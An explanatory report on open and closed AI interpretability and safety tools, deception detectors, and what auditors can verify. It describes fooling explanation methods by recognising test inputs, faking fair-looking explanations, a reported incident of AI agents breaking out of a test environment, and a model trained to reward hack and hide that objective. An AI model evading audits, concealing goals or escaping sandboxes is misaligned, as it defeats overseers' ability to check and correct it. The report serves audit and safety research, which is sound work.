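# Closed and open tools for AI interpretability and safety: audits, trade secrets, patents and regulatory review

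## Interpretability and safety tools, and the parts of them that can be kept secret

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through dozens of layers to produce the next word. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of other numbers, called weights, that determine these computations. Even the people who trained the model cannot tell from its weights why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers build tools to find out, and safety engineers build tools that test a model's behaviour or screen its input and output text.

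AI companies cite results from interpretability and safety tools when they argue that a model is safe to release. An outsider who wants to check the argument may find that the company withholds the tool or the target model, which is the AI model the tool examines. A company that releases one often still withholds the other. A tool is open if anyone can download its code and trained parts under a licence that lets them run and change it. It is closed if outsiders cannot inspect its code, trained parts, data or settings. Many tools have some open parts and some closed ones.

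### The main kinds of tool

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property, such as lying, from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher gives the model a few hundred honest and dishonest statements, records the activations at some layer for each, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. The formula is often a weighted sum, w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The researcher then picks a threshold above which a score counts as a lie. The trained part of such a probe is a few thousand numbers, small enough to send by email.

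With a probe, researchers find only the property they went looking for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such choice in advance. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active "features", which people then try to label. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* sets out how Goodfire, an interpretability startup, did this in 2024 for Llama 3 8B, a model whose weights Meta publishes. The autoencoder takes the activations x from layer 19 and computes

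h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so h is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the few that remain. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖h‖₁. The first term grows as x̂ gets further from x, the second term grows when many features are active at once, and β sets the balance between them.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). Feature 31,164,353 responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. However, the autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations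 unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest one never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Circuit tracing follows how features influence one another from layer to layer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may activate features for Texas and then features for Austin. The tracing software draws this as an "attribution graph", with arrows from each feature to the ones it affects. The features come from a stand-in network, such as a cross-layer transcoder, trained to imitate the model's layers. The imitation is imperfect, so Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only "partially" reveal the model's steps.

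Safety classifiers usually work on text alone. A chatbot company might run each request through a classifier trained to recognise instructions for making weapons, and refuse the requests that score too high. Meta publishes the weights of its classifier, Llama Guard. Anthropic has described how it builds its "constitutional classifiers" but has not released the trained classifiers.

Evaluation software runs tests on a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes a widely used example called Inspect. Inspect gives a model a set of tasks, records what the model does and grades the results. The tasks might be a few hundred chemistry questions with an answer key, or a programming job inside a sealed-off computer.

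### Black-box and white-box access

Inspect and most safety classifiers need only black-box access to the target model, meaning its inputs and outputs, which any chatbot customer can see. Probes, autoencoders and circuit tracing need white-box access, which adds the weights and activations. So even if a company published its lie-detecting probe in full, outsiders couldn't use it without access to the model's activations.

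Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts interpretability tools, lets users send prompts to Llama 3.3 70B and see which features become active, without downloading the model. When its batch service opened in late 2025, it took up to four prompts at a time, of at most 256 tokens each. That is enough to look up how a feature behaves, but it would be awkward for searching ten thousand conversations.

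What a user can test also depends on whether they can change the activations or only read them. If a company claims that a feature causes deceptive answers, the natural test is to turn the feature up or down and see how the answers change. Goodfire's procedure edits the autoencoder's feature values, h, rebuilds the activations from them, adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and runs the rest of the model on the result. An evaluator who has only a file of recorded activations can measure correlations but cannot run this experiment.

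### What a company can publish or withhold

Suppose a company reports that its lie-detecting probe flagged none of ten thousand test conversations. The company can publish or withhold each component used to produce that result separately.

Companies release the method description most readily. Other researchers can use it to build a similar probe, but not to reproduce the original exactly. The code specifies details that descriptions tend to omit, such as whether the probe scores every token or only the last one. With the trained parameters, here w and b, an outsider can run the actual detector on new examples.

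An autoencoder's features come out of training without names, so they have to be labeled separately. To label a feature, Goodfire showed Claude a range of texts that activate it and asked what they had in common. It then scored the label by testing whether a model could use it to tell a text that activates the feature from one that does not. Goodfire reported that the labels were weakest for many of the most influential features, which tend to be active on punctuation and special formatting tokens. Labels and weights are separate files, so a company can release either without the other.

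Data and prompts include the examples that trained the tool and the instructions for grading its results. An experiment in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) shows why the grading instructions matter. The team strengthened a feature to make the model describe the Andromeda galaxy like a pirate, and had Claude grade the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and pirate style. At a steering strength of 1.4, every factual statement in the answer was wrong but the grade was still high, presumably because nobody had asked Claude to check facts. A reader who saw the scores but not the grading prompt could easily have concluded that steering does no harm.

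The threshold at which a detector raises an alarm is a single number that can decide the result. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, which measures how well it separates two classes across all possible thresholds, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A company can therefore publish an excellent AUROC without disclosing the threshold it uses, which could be so high that the detector never raises an alarm. The logs, which record what the model did and the score each conversation got, would show how close the missed conversations came to the threshold.

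The last component is access to the target model, and "open" models usually provide less of it than the word suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable downloadable model releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Some smaller projects release more. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory that also publishes its training data, described how Goodfire had used that data to trace unwanted behaviour in a model back to individual training examples, which would not have been possible with the weights alone.

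### Released and unreleased tools compared

The table shows the situation in late 2026. Silico is the platform Goodfire now sells, and Gemma Scope is a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on Google's open-weight Gemma models.

| Tool | What outsiders can get | What stays private | Target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's autoencoders for Llama | Method, trained weights | Features removed before release | Open weights |
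| Goodfire's Silico | Use of the platform, on request and for a fee | Code, in-house methods and probes | The customer's own |
| Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet | Method, examples of features | Trained weights | Closed, since retired |
| Anthropic's circuit-tracing library | Code, transcoders for small models | The counterparts for Claude | Open weights |
| Gemma Scope | Method, trained weights, labels | Training text | Open weights |
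| Inspect | Code | Any tests that a user holds back | Any model the user can query |

Goodfire has moved between these positions more than once. In December 2024 it launched Ember, which it described as the first hosted interpretability service. Customers sent text to Goodfire's servers and could read or adjust the features of two Llama models. Prices ranged from $0.35 per million tokens for small models to $1.90 for large ones, according to Contrary Research, an investment research group. Goodfire then released the autoencoders behind the service as well. By February 2026 it had deprecated its demonstration interface and the API through which other software used the service. Neuronpedia still hosts the openly released 70B autoencoder, with labels of its own.

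However, McGrath and colleagues report that before the release Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the autoencoder for the smaller Llama model and 3.5% from the one for the larger model. Those figures include dead features, whose removal loses nothing useful. Most of the harmful features removed concerned graphic descriptions of crime. It is reasonable to leave these out of a public tool, but a safety auditor might want them more than any others. Goodfire offers the full set to safety researchers who ask.

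With Silico, Goodfire has gone back to selling access. Businesses pay $1,000 a month per seat, and research projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can easily cost seven figures, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam. The company plans to charge safety researchers less. Balsam also said Goodfire has no hidden research agenda. The company continues to publish papers.

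Under Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use*, customers keep ownership of their models and data, while Goodfire owns the methods, probes, evaluations and algorithms it supplies. Customers may not reverse engineer the software and must keep Goodfire's trade secrets confidential for as long as the law protects them. Ownership of a finished analysis is less clear, because "reports" and "analyses" appear in the definitions of both Goodfire's property and the customer's "Workflow Data". The difference seems to depend on whether Goodfire provided the report or the customer's use of the platform generated it. A customer would have to settle this before giving an auditor everything behind a safety claim. Goodfire also gives no warranty that the results are accurate, which is ordinary for software but matters when a result is used as evidence.

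All this matters more as Goodfire becomes more influential. It raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. It has also agreed to assess OpenAI's systems from inside the company. OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire's papers do not show how well its methods work on the most important models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on two recent Goodfire papers, testingthewaters (2026) regretted that outsiders have "no idea" whether the techniques apply to laboratories' models with unpublished architectures, but expected at least some of the work to carry over.

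Anthropic's two rows show opposite choices about what to release. Templeton and colleagues published the full training formula for the Claude autoencoders and many examples of features. Citing safety and competition, they left out the size of the model, removed the units from some plots and used a simplified tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). Publishing the trained autoencoders would have been of limited use to outsiders, who could not have fed them Claude's activations. Outsiders can use the circuit-tracing library because it works on other people's open models. Others have also kept adding to it. Neuronpedia lists public transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and a library from the research group EleutherAI for training more on modest hardware. These models are far smaller than a current Claude, so outsiders can check that the method works but not whether Anthropic's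 findings about Claude are right.

Gemma Scope comes closest to being fully open, since the tool and the target model's weights are both available. Google DeepMind has not released the text it used to train the autoencoders, which resembles Gemma's own unpublished training data. Because the tool is open, other people can repair it. Neuronpedia has replaced many of the original feature labels with ones from newer models, and anyone can download the new labels. Google DeepMind's team has lowered its hopes of fully reverse-engineering a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with seven colleagues in December 2025, describes a turn towards narrower problems with measurable results.

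Laboratories that use Inspect can keep their test questions secret. The tool's code is public under a permissive licence, so anyone can verify that it counts correct answers properly, but readers of a result may know nothing about the questions. Laboratories have a decent reason to keep questions private, since a model may train on published ones and then score well without having the skill.

### Who checks, and what they usually see

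Independent researchers have the same access as the public. They can run open tools on open-weight models and query closed models through a paid service, within the company's terms of use. They rarely get access to a closed model's activations.

Contracted evaluators get more access by agreement with the company, and the amount varies widely. After AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes, drawing on METR's report, that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either. In the terms used above, the evaluators had the logs but not even black-box access to the target.

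A notified body is an organisation that an EU state designates to check that certain products meet EU law before sale. It mainly reviews the manufacturer's technical documentation, but can ask for tests or closer access if the documents are not enough. Regulators can often demand documents, and in some cases access to the model, but must keep what they learn confidential. Courts rely on what the parties submit, but if one side's case depends on a secret program, a judge can order the program's owner to show the code to the other side's expert, usually while forbidding the expert to share it.

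## What must be disclosed before a closed tool's result can be checked

Suppose a company with a closed detector announces that "our detector catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones". Real researchers have published almost the same numbers. Outsiders have only the company's sentence, and before they can check it, they need to know what the company counted as deception, which answers it tested, where it set the threshold, how many versions of the detector it tried, and which version of the target model it used. Most of this information would do little to help a competitor copy the detector.

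### What the company counted as deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Many answers that look deceptive don't clearly fit this definition. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned a reflex. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, also had Gemini 2.5 Pro play a guard hiding a security breach from the US President. Gemini lied, but it also wrote stage directions about its own posture and gaze, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it stuck to this so firmly under questioning that they thought its belief had changed. If so, Gemini was mistaken about its identity rather than lying.

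A company could put all of these cases in its test and call them deceptive. If 95 of every 100 cases are role-play and the other 5 are strategic lies, a detector that catches 98% of the role-play but only 40% of the strategic lies still catches 95% overall.

A tool may not detect what its name suggests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight published probes and found that some "deception probes" had in effect learned to detect lies. Such a probe could miss a model that misleads people using only true statements.

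### Which answers the company tested

The test needs answers that have been correctly labeled as lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, checked the labels in one public dataset. In that dataset, a model counts as lying if it answers a question about dangerous science correctly in a neutral setting but wrongly once the user mentions a harmful purpose. An automated checker disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the answers marked as lies. The checker makes mistakes too, but if a third of the "lies" were mislabeled, a perfect lie detector would flag only about two thirds of them. A detector that flagged 95% would have to be responding to something other than lying, perhaps the wording of the prompts.

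Results also depend on how the lies came about. Most testers instruct a model to lie. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to keep a secret, such as a fixed belief about the user's sex, and selected examples where the model's written reasoning revealed the secret. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Chance is 0.5, and the invented detector would score 0.97. A probe built to a published design from Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluator, fell from a median of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained ones. It also did badly when the team merely prompted a model to keep the secret about the user's sex, so the training was not the only problem.

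Probes did better in *Telling FIBS* (2026), where the best ones caught more steps of sabotage by AI agents than a second AI model did by reading the transcripts, with both set to wrongly flag 1% of honest steps. The two studies tested different probes on different behaviour, and a reader who saw only the headline percentages could not tell why the results differ.

The number of test cases matters as well. If the company's tool caught 19 of 20 deceptive answers, the company can report a 95% detection rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. With 285 out of 300, it narrows to roughly 92–97%. Even a tool that misses none of 300 deceptive answers could have a true miss rate of about 0.5%. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of missing none is (1 − m)^300, which drops to 5% when m is about 1%, so the test rules out only miss rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence.

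This calculation treats the 300 tests as independent, but 300 paraphrases of one lie would be closer to a single test. Cooney and colleagues' set of prompted lies and honest answers has about 5,000 entries but only 64 different prompts that induce lying.

### Where the company set the threshold

Apollo Research reported in 2025 that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, which is very close to the invented claim. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe from its description but could not match that figure. As described, the probe averages its scores over the tokens of an answer, but the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled from all the calibration answers, so the 1% did not refer to whole answers. When the team corrected this, the catch rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

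They could find the cause because Apollo had published its code. With only the written description, outsiders would have got a lower number without knowing whether the mistake was their own.

On the trained lies, the Apollo-style probe was barely better than chance at the threshold the team had set in advance. AUROC alone would not have revealed this, because it was still 0.75, meaning the probe tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers.

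### How rare deception is in practice

Even if both of the company's percentages are right, most of the alarms may be false. Let p be the share of answers that are deceptive, c the catch rate and f the rate of false alarms on honest answers. The share of flags that are correct is

p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

With c = 95% and f = 1%, 100,000 answers give the following results.

| Share of answers that are deceptive | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | Flags that are correct |
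|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 or 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Test sets often contain about as many lies as honest answers, as in the first row. Real use is probably closer to the last two, although nobody knows the true rate.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in detectors for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. If 1 in 1,000 cases were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. The choice of harmless cases mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, because the detectors flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones. Likewise, the invented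 company's 1% could come from tests on small talk, and the rate could be much higher for honest answers about awkward subjects.

There was a public dispute over which of these error rates to use for COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it unfair to Black defendants because of its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it had labeled high-risk. Its developer, Northpointe, defended it by citing the share of high-risk labels that turned out to be wrong. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the dispute to show that auditors can reach opposite verdicts from the same data if nobody has chosen the criterion first.

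A detector can still be useful when about nine in ten of its flags are wrong. In the third row of the table, reviewers would read about 1,100 answers instead of 100,000 and find 95 of the 100 lies. However, a flag on its own would be weak evidence that a particular answer was deceptive.

### How many versions the company tried

If 20 useless detectors each have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Luck can also make a decent detector look better than it is. Suppose a company has 20 variants that each truly catch 90% of lies, and it tests each of them on 100 lies. The chance that at least one variant catches 95 or more is about 70%. The company can then publish that variant's result without disclosing the other 19.

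Both figures assume that the variants' results are independent. Variants of one probe, tested on the same answers, tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. They find that 27 variants can call for the same correction as anywhere from 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. They use 27 because Meta tested that many private variants on a public ranking before it launched Llama 4, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented. Yang and Chen also checked 394 leads of one model over the next on another leaderboard, and only three were statistically convincing even before any correction for hidden variants.

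A company can also choose how to score the answers after seeing the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety finding. For example, GPT-5.2 got the highest score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on multiple-choice questions, while Opus 4.6 got the highest on open-ended ones.

The remedies are well known. The company can require stronger evidence from each test, such as a 0.25% significance level instead of 5% when it runs 20 tests. It can also choose its detector using one set of answers and report the result on a second, untouched set, as Cooney and colleagues did. But unless the company registered a plan beforehand, an outsider has to trust its count of the tests or its word that it left the second set alone. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls such registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety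 evaluation.

### Which version of the target model it used

Companies update their models often, and a detector that works on one release may do worse on the next. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo-style probe for each model they tested. Its balanced accuracy was 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B and 0.84 on Qwen 3.6 27B, a later release of the same size. A variant with more varied training data improved from 0.82 to 0.92. A company could therefore make either probe look better by choosing which release to test. A probe trained on the old release might do even worse on the new one, since an update can change the activations that the probe relies on. So the company has to name the exact release and test again when it changes.

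### How to fake an explanation

The company might also explain individual results, for example by saying that the detector cleared an answer because no feature linked to concealment was active. Outsiders who see only the explanation can't tell whether the company made it up. Research on this problem began with simpler models that make decisions about loans or criminal defendants.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, used that word for giving the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The shares of men and women it predicted to be high earners differed by 13 percentage points. Their program, LaundryML, then searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitate the model but look fairer. It minimized

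(1 − β)·error + β·unfairness + λK

where the error is how often the rules disagree with the model, K is the number of rules, β sets how much a fair appearance counts, and λ penalizes long lists. The best list agreed with the model on 91% of people and had a gap of only 5.8 points. A dishonest company could show these rules to an auditor as its "explanation". On data about offenders in Florida, the program cut a racial gap from 17 points to 8, but the rules agreed with the model only 75% of the time. Individual complaints were easier to deal with. For every woman in the census data whose case they tried, the team found rules that gave the model's actual decision about her and showed no unfairness at all among people similar to her.

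An auditor who generates the explanations independently can be fooled too. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools, explain a decision by altering the input many times and watching how the output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) noticed that the altered inputs look artificial and trained a classifier to recognise them. They then built a model that judged real people purely by race but switched to a harmless rule whenever it received an artificial input. On data about 6,172 defendants, LIME named an irrelevant feature as the most important one in every test case, and SHAP did so in 84%. When the harmless rule used two irrelevant features, the attack worked on SHAP in 67% of cases. Volkswagen used a similar trick in its diesel cars, with software that recognised emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them.

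Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved that a user can never detect a lie from a single explanation given by a remote service. A bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour can always give another reason that fits. Similarly, a company can make a discriminatory decision, construct a fair model that gives the same answer for that one person, and explain the fair model instead.

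A tester can detect a false explanation by comparing several. If a bouncer says he turned someone away for wearing white shoes, then lets in somebody else in white shoes, the reason was false. Le Merrer and Trédan looked for such contradictions in a credit-risk model by comparing customers who differed only in sensitive features. They estimated that a tester would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction when all four sensitive features varied, and 2,555 pairs when only sex and marital status did. A company could block anyone who sent that many queries.

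More recent work has found subtler forms of manipulation, and some defences. A decision often has several correct explanations, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines how a company can show only the most flattering one without saying anything false. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows how a company could doctor the dataset it gives the auditor, and tests statistical methods for detecting this. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack by Slack and colleagues and proposes a way to score explanations, which always rated the correct one above the manipulated ones. A company that knew about the score might still find a way around it. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), fairwashing remains possible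 even when a model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

These experiments show what a dishonest company could do, not that any AI company has done it. They also concern small classifiers, and faking a convincing attribution graph for a language model might be harder. Still, an outsider who sees only a feature's label cannot check whether the detector used the feature.

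### Testing the detector on hidden cases

The company could reply that an independent checker doesn't need to look inside the detector. The checker can collect answers the company has never seen, run the closed detector on them and count the errors. If it catches 95% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers, the claim is true, however the detector works. Medical researchers judge diagnostic tests in much the same way, by comparing their results with those of a trusted reference test. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* explains that STARD, a checklist for reporting such comparisons, includes definitions of both tests, their timing and the flow of patients through the study.

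This is a good reply, and it deals with several of the problems above. The number of variants the company tried no longer matters, because only one of them is run on the new test. The mistake in Apollo's threshold would have shown up as a low catch rate, even if nobody could see the code. About 300 lies and 3,000 honest answers would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within about three percentage points and the false alarm rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

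A test on hidden cases works only if the company fixes the detector and its threshold beforehand, the checker knows the right answers, and the cases resemble real use. A test of a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons can meet these conditions fairly well, since experts can write new requests and agree on most of the labels. If the company claims only that the classifier blocks a certain share of such requests, hidden cases are enough to check the claim, although the checker needs new ones for each version.

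A deception detector is harder to check, because the checker may not know the right answers. People can write prompts that make a model lie, but Smith and colleagues argue that we lack examples of strategic deception that we can label with confidence. They also warn that a test designed for one model may not suit another. A good score on a hidden set of prompted lies therefore shows only that the detector catches prompted lies. The company needs evidence about how the detector works to argue that it would also catch a model with secret aims, and outsiders can't check that evidence while the detector stays closed. Cooney and colleagues had full access to the detectors they tested, and they still conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

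Hidden cases also fail if the company deploys something different from what the checker tested. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a company could introduce this way. Suppose a lender approves half of the applicants in each of two groups of 1,000, and an auditor checks 200 decisions. After the audit, the lender switches to a model that agrees with the old one on those 200 people but can differ on everyone else. The lender wants to approve the 500 people it had rejected in one group and reject the 500 it had approved in the other, so it has N = 1,000 decisions to change. If the audit covers B decisions and the larger group has s people, the gap in approval rates can grow by at least (N − B)/s. Here that is (1,000 − 200)/1,000, or 80 percentage points, whichever 200 decisions the auditor picks.

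That is a worst case, because it assumes that the company knows exactly which decisions the auditor checked and can alter the model freely everywhere else. In the experiments, real models allowed less manipulation than the formula does. A checker who can send new cases to the live system without warning is in a much stronger position, because the company can't tailor the model to cases it hasn't seen. The new cases have to look like ordinary traffic, or the company could recognise them and treat them differently.

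## How much access to a model changes what an auditor finds

A checker can test a closed detector on hidden cases without seeing inside it. Some companies have argued that auditors can examine the target model the same way. In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls that claim unsubstantiated and argues that rigorous audits need white-box access.

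Their main reason is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model accepts, so asking it questions can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently by calculating which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Activations might even provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, if no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

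Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, see more value in black-box access. They argue that a model's replies show how it will behave in practice, that the same test works on any architecture, and that the company runs less risk than it would with stronger access. They treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leave open when auditors need more. Several teams have since run experiments to investigate that question.

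### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three resources at once. Access ranged from the model's output alone, through its numerical confidence, to its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor. Compute meant the size of the auditor's own neural network, which they call a probe even when it sees only the model's replies. They ran every combination 64 times, using eight draws of the data and eight random starting points for the probe. Combinations with equal scores can be joined by lines, like contours on a map. If a line connects high access and little data to low access and plenty of data, an auditor can make up for less access with more data, or the reverse.

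In the simplest task, the auditor estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five numeric inputs, one of which marks the group, and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

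A fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs. The auditor's main problem in measuring it is sampling error, and access to the hidden layers doesn't enlarge the sample. If a classifier approves about half of each group and the auditor simply compares approval rates, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 with two people per group and 0.1 with fifty.

Access mattered much more when the auditor had to detect manipulation. In this test, a simulated company received a query but returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the prediction while keeping the model's confidence about the same. The audited models were 1,500 similar small classifiers. Probes given only the yes-or-no prediction had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of probe size or the number of queries. On average, adding the confidence score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden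 layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. With all of these available, the average AUROC was still only about 0.69, although that average includes probes trained on a single query per classifier.

A black-box auditor might do better than this suggests. The probe evaluated each reply separately, so it couldn't detect contradictions between replies, which Le Merrer and Trédan proposed using to catch a lying bouncer. The result also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the company used the nearest input with the opposite prediction, without matching the confidence. The classifier is least sure about such inputs, so the confidence score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly.

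The team tested lie detection on four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" is true, and a system prompt instructs the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The table shows mean AUROC over the 64 runs with the largest probe. Log-probabilities measure how much probability the model assigned to each word of its reply, and the hidden layer is the recorded layer nearest the output.

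| Target model | 3,000 transcripts, reply text only | 3,000 transcripts, with log-probabilities | 100 transcripts, with one hidden layer too | 3,000 transcripts, with one hidden layer too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Mean | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

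On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored higher (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts alone (0.90), and 3,000 transcripts with a hidden layer scored highest (0.98). The first difference depends heavily on Qwen. Gemma's two scores are practically equal, and Mistral's score is higher with 3,000 transcripts alone. Without Qwen, the averages would be 0.905 with the hidden layer and 0.910 without it. If regulators based an access rule on one model, it could be wrong for the next.

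Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A simple weighted sum did about as well as the best neural network in almost every case, so an auditor wouldn't need much computing power for this task.

One resource can substitute for another when both supply the same information. With the reply text alone, a probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.850 using 1,800 transcripts. With log-probabilities added, it reached 0.847 using 560, so in this test the log-probabilities had about the same effect as tripling the data. Presumably a probe trained on more examples can learn from the wording some of what it would otherwise get directly from them. In the manipulation task, no such substitution was possible at the lowest level of access, because a single yes-or-no answer gives no information about which input produced it.

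The high scores also apply only to the kind of lie the team trained the probe on. With every recorded layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on others. The probes did fairly well (0.81) when Llama claimed a personality trait opposite to its usual self-description. They scored at chance when Llama or Mistral chose a wrong letter in a multiple-choice question about weapons. More training data made hidden-layer probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies.

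One likely reason is that the team recorded the activations with the system prompt still in place. A probe with hidden-layer access could partly be detecting the instruction to deceive, which would be absent if a model lied without being told to. Cooney and colleagues saw a similar drop when they moved from lies the model was prompted to tell to lies it was trained to tell.

The contour maps also need some caution because they show the best of the 64 runs on the test set, the same problem as when a company publishes the best of 20 detectors. The effect is often small. For Mistral, with reply text alone and a small probe, the mean score was 0.777 and the best was 0.806. But for the smallest probe on Qwen, with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, scores varied so much between random starting points (a standard deviation of 0.131) that the best run is a poor guide to what an auditor should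 expect. The table above avoids this problem by using means, but the fairness figures come at least partly from the maps.

The fairness and manipulation results also come from tiny classifiers. The team could train probes on more than a thousand of them with known answers, and no auditor of a commercial language model has a collection like that. The experiments did not include fine-tuning the target or reading its training data, both of which mattered in auditing games.

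### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, describes a well-known example. The model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers instead of doing what its designers wanted. The flaws were biases the researchers had made up, and they also trained the model to conceal its objective. Three of the four auditing teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find it.

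This is only limited support for Casper and colleagues. It's one failure, and the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the outcome doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

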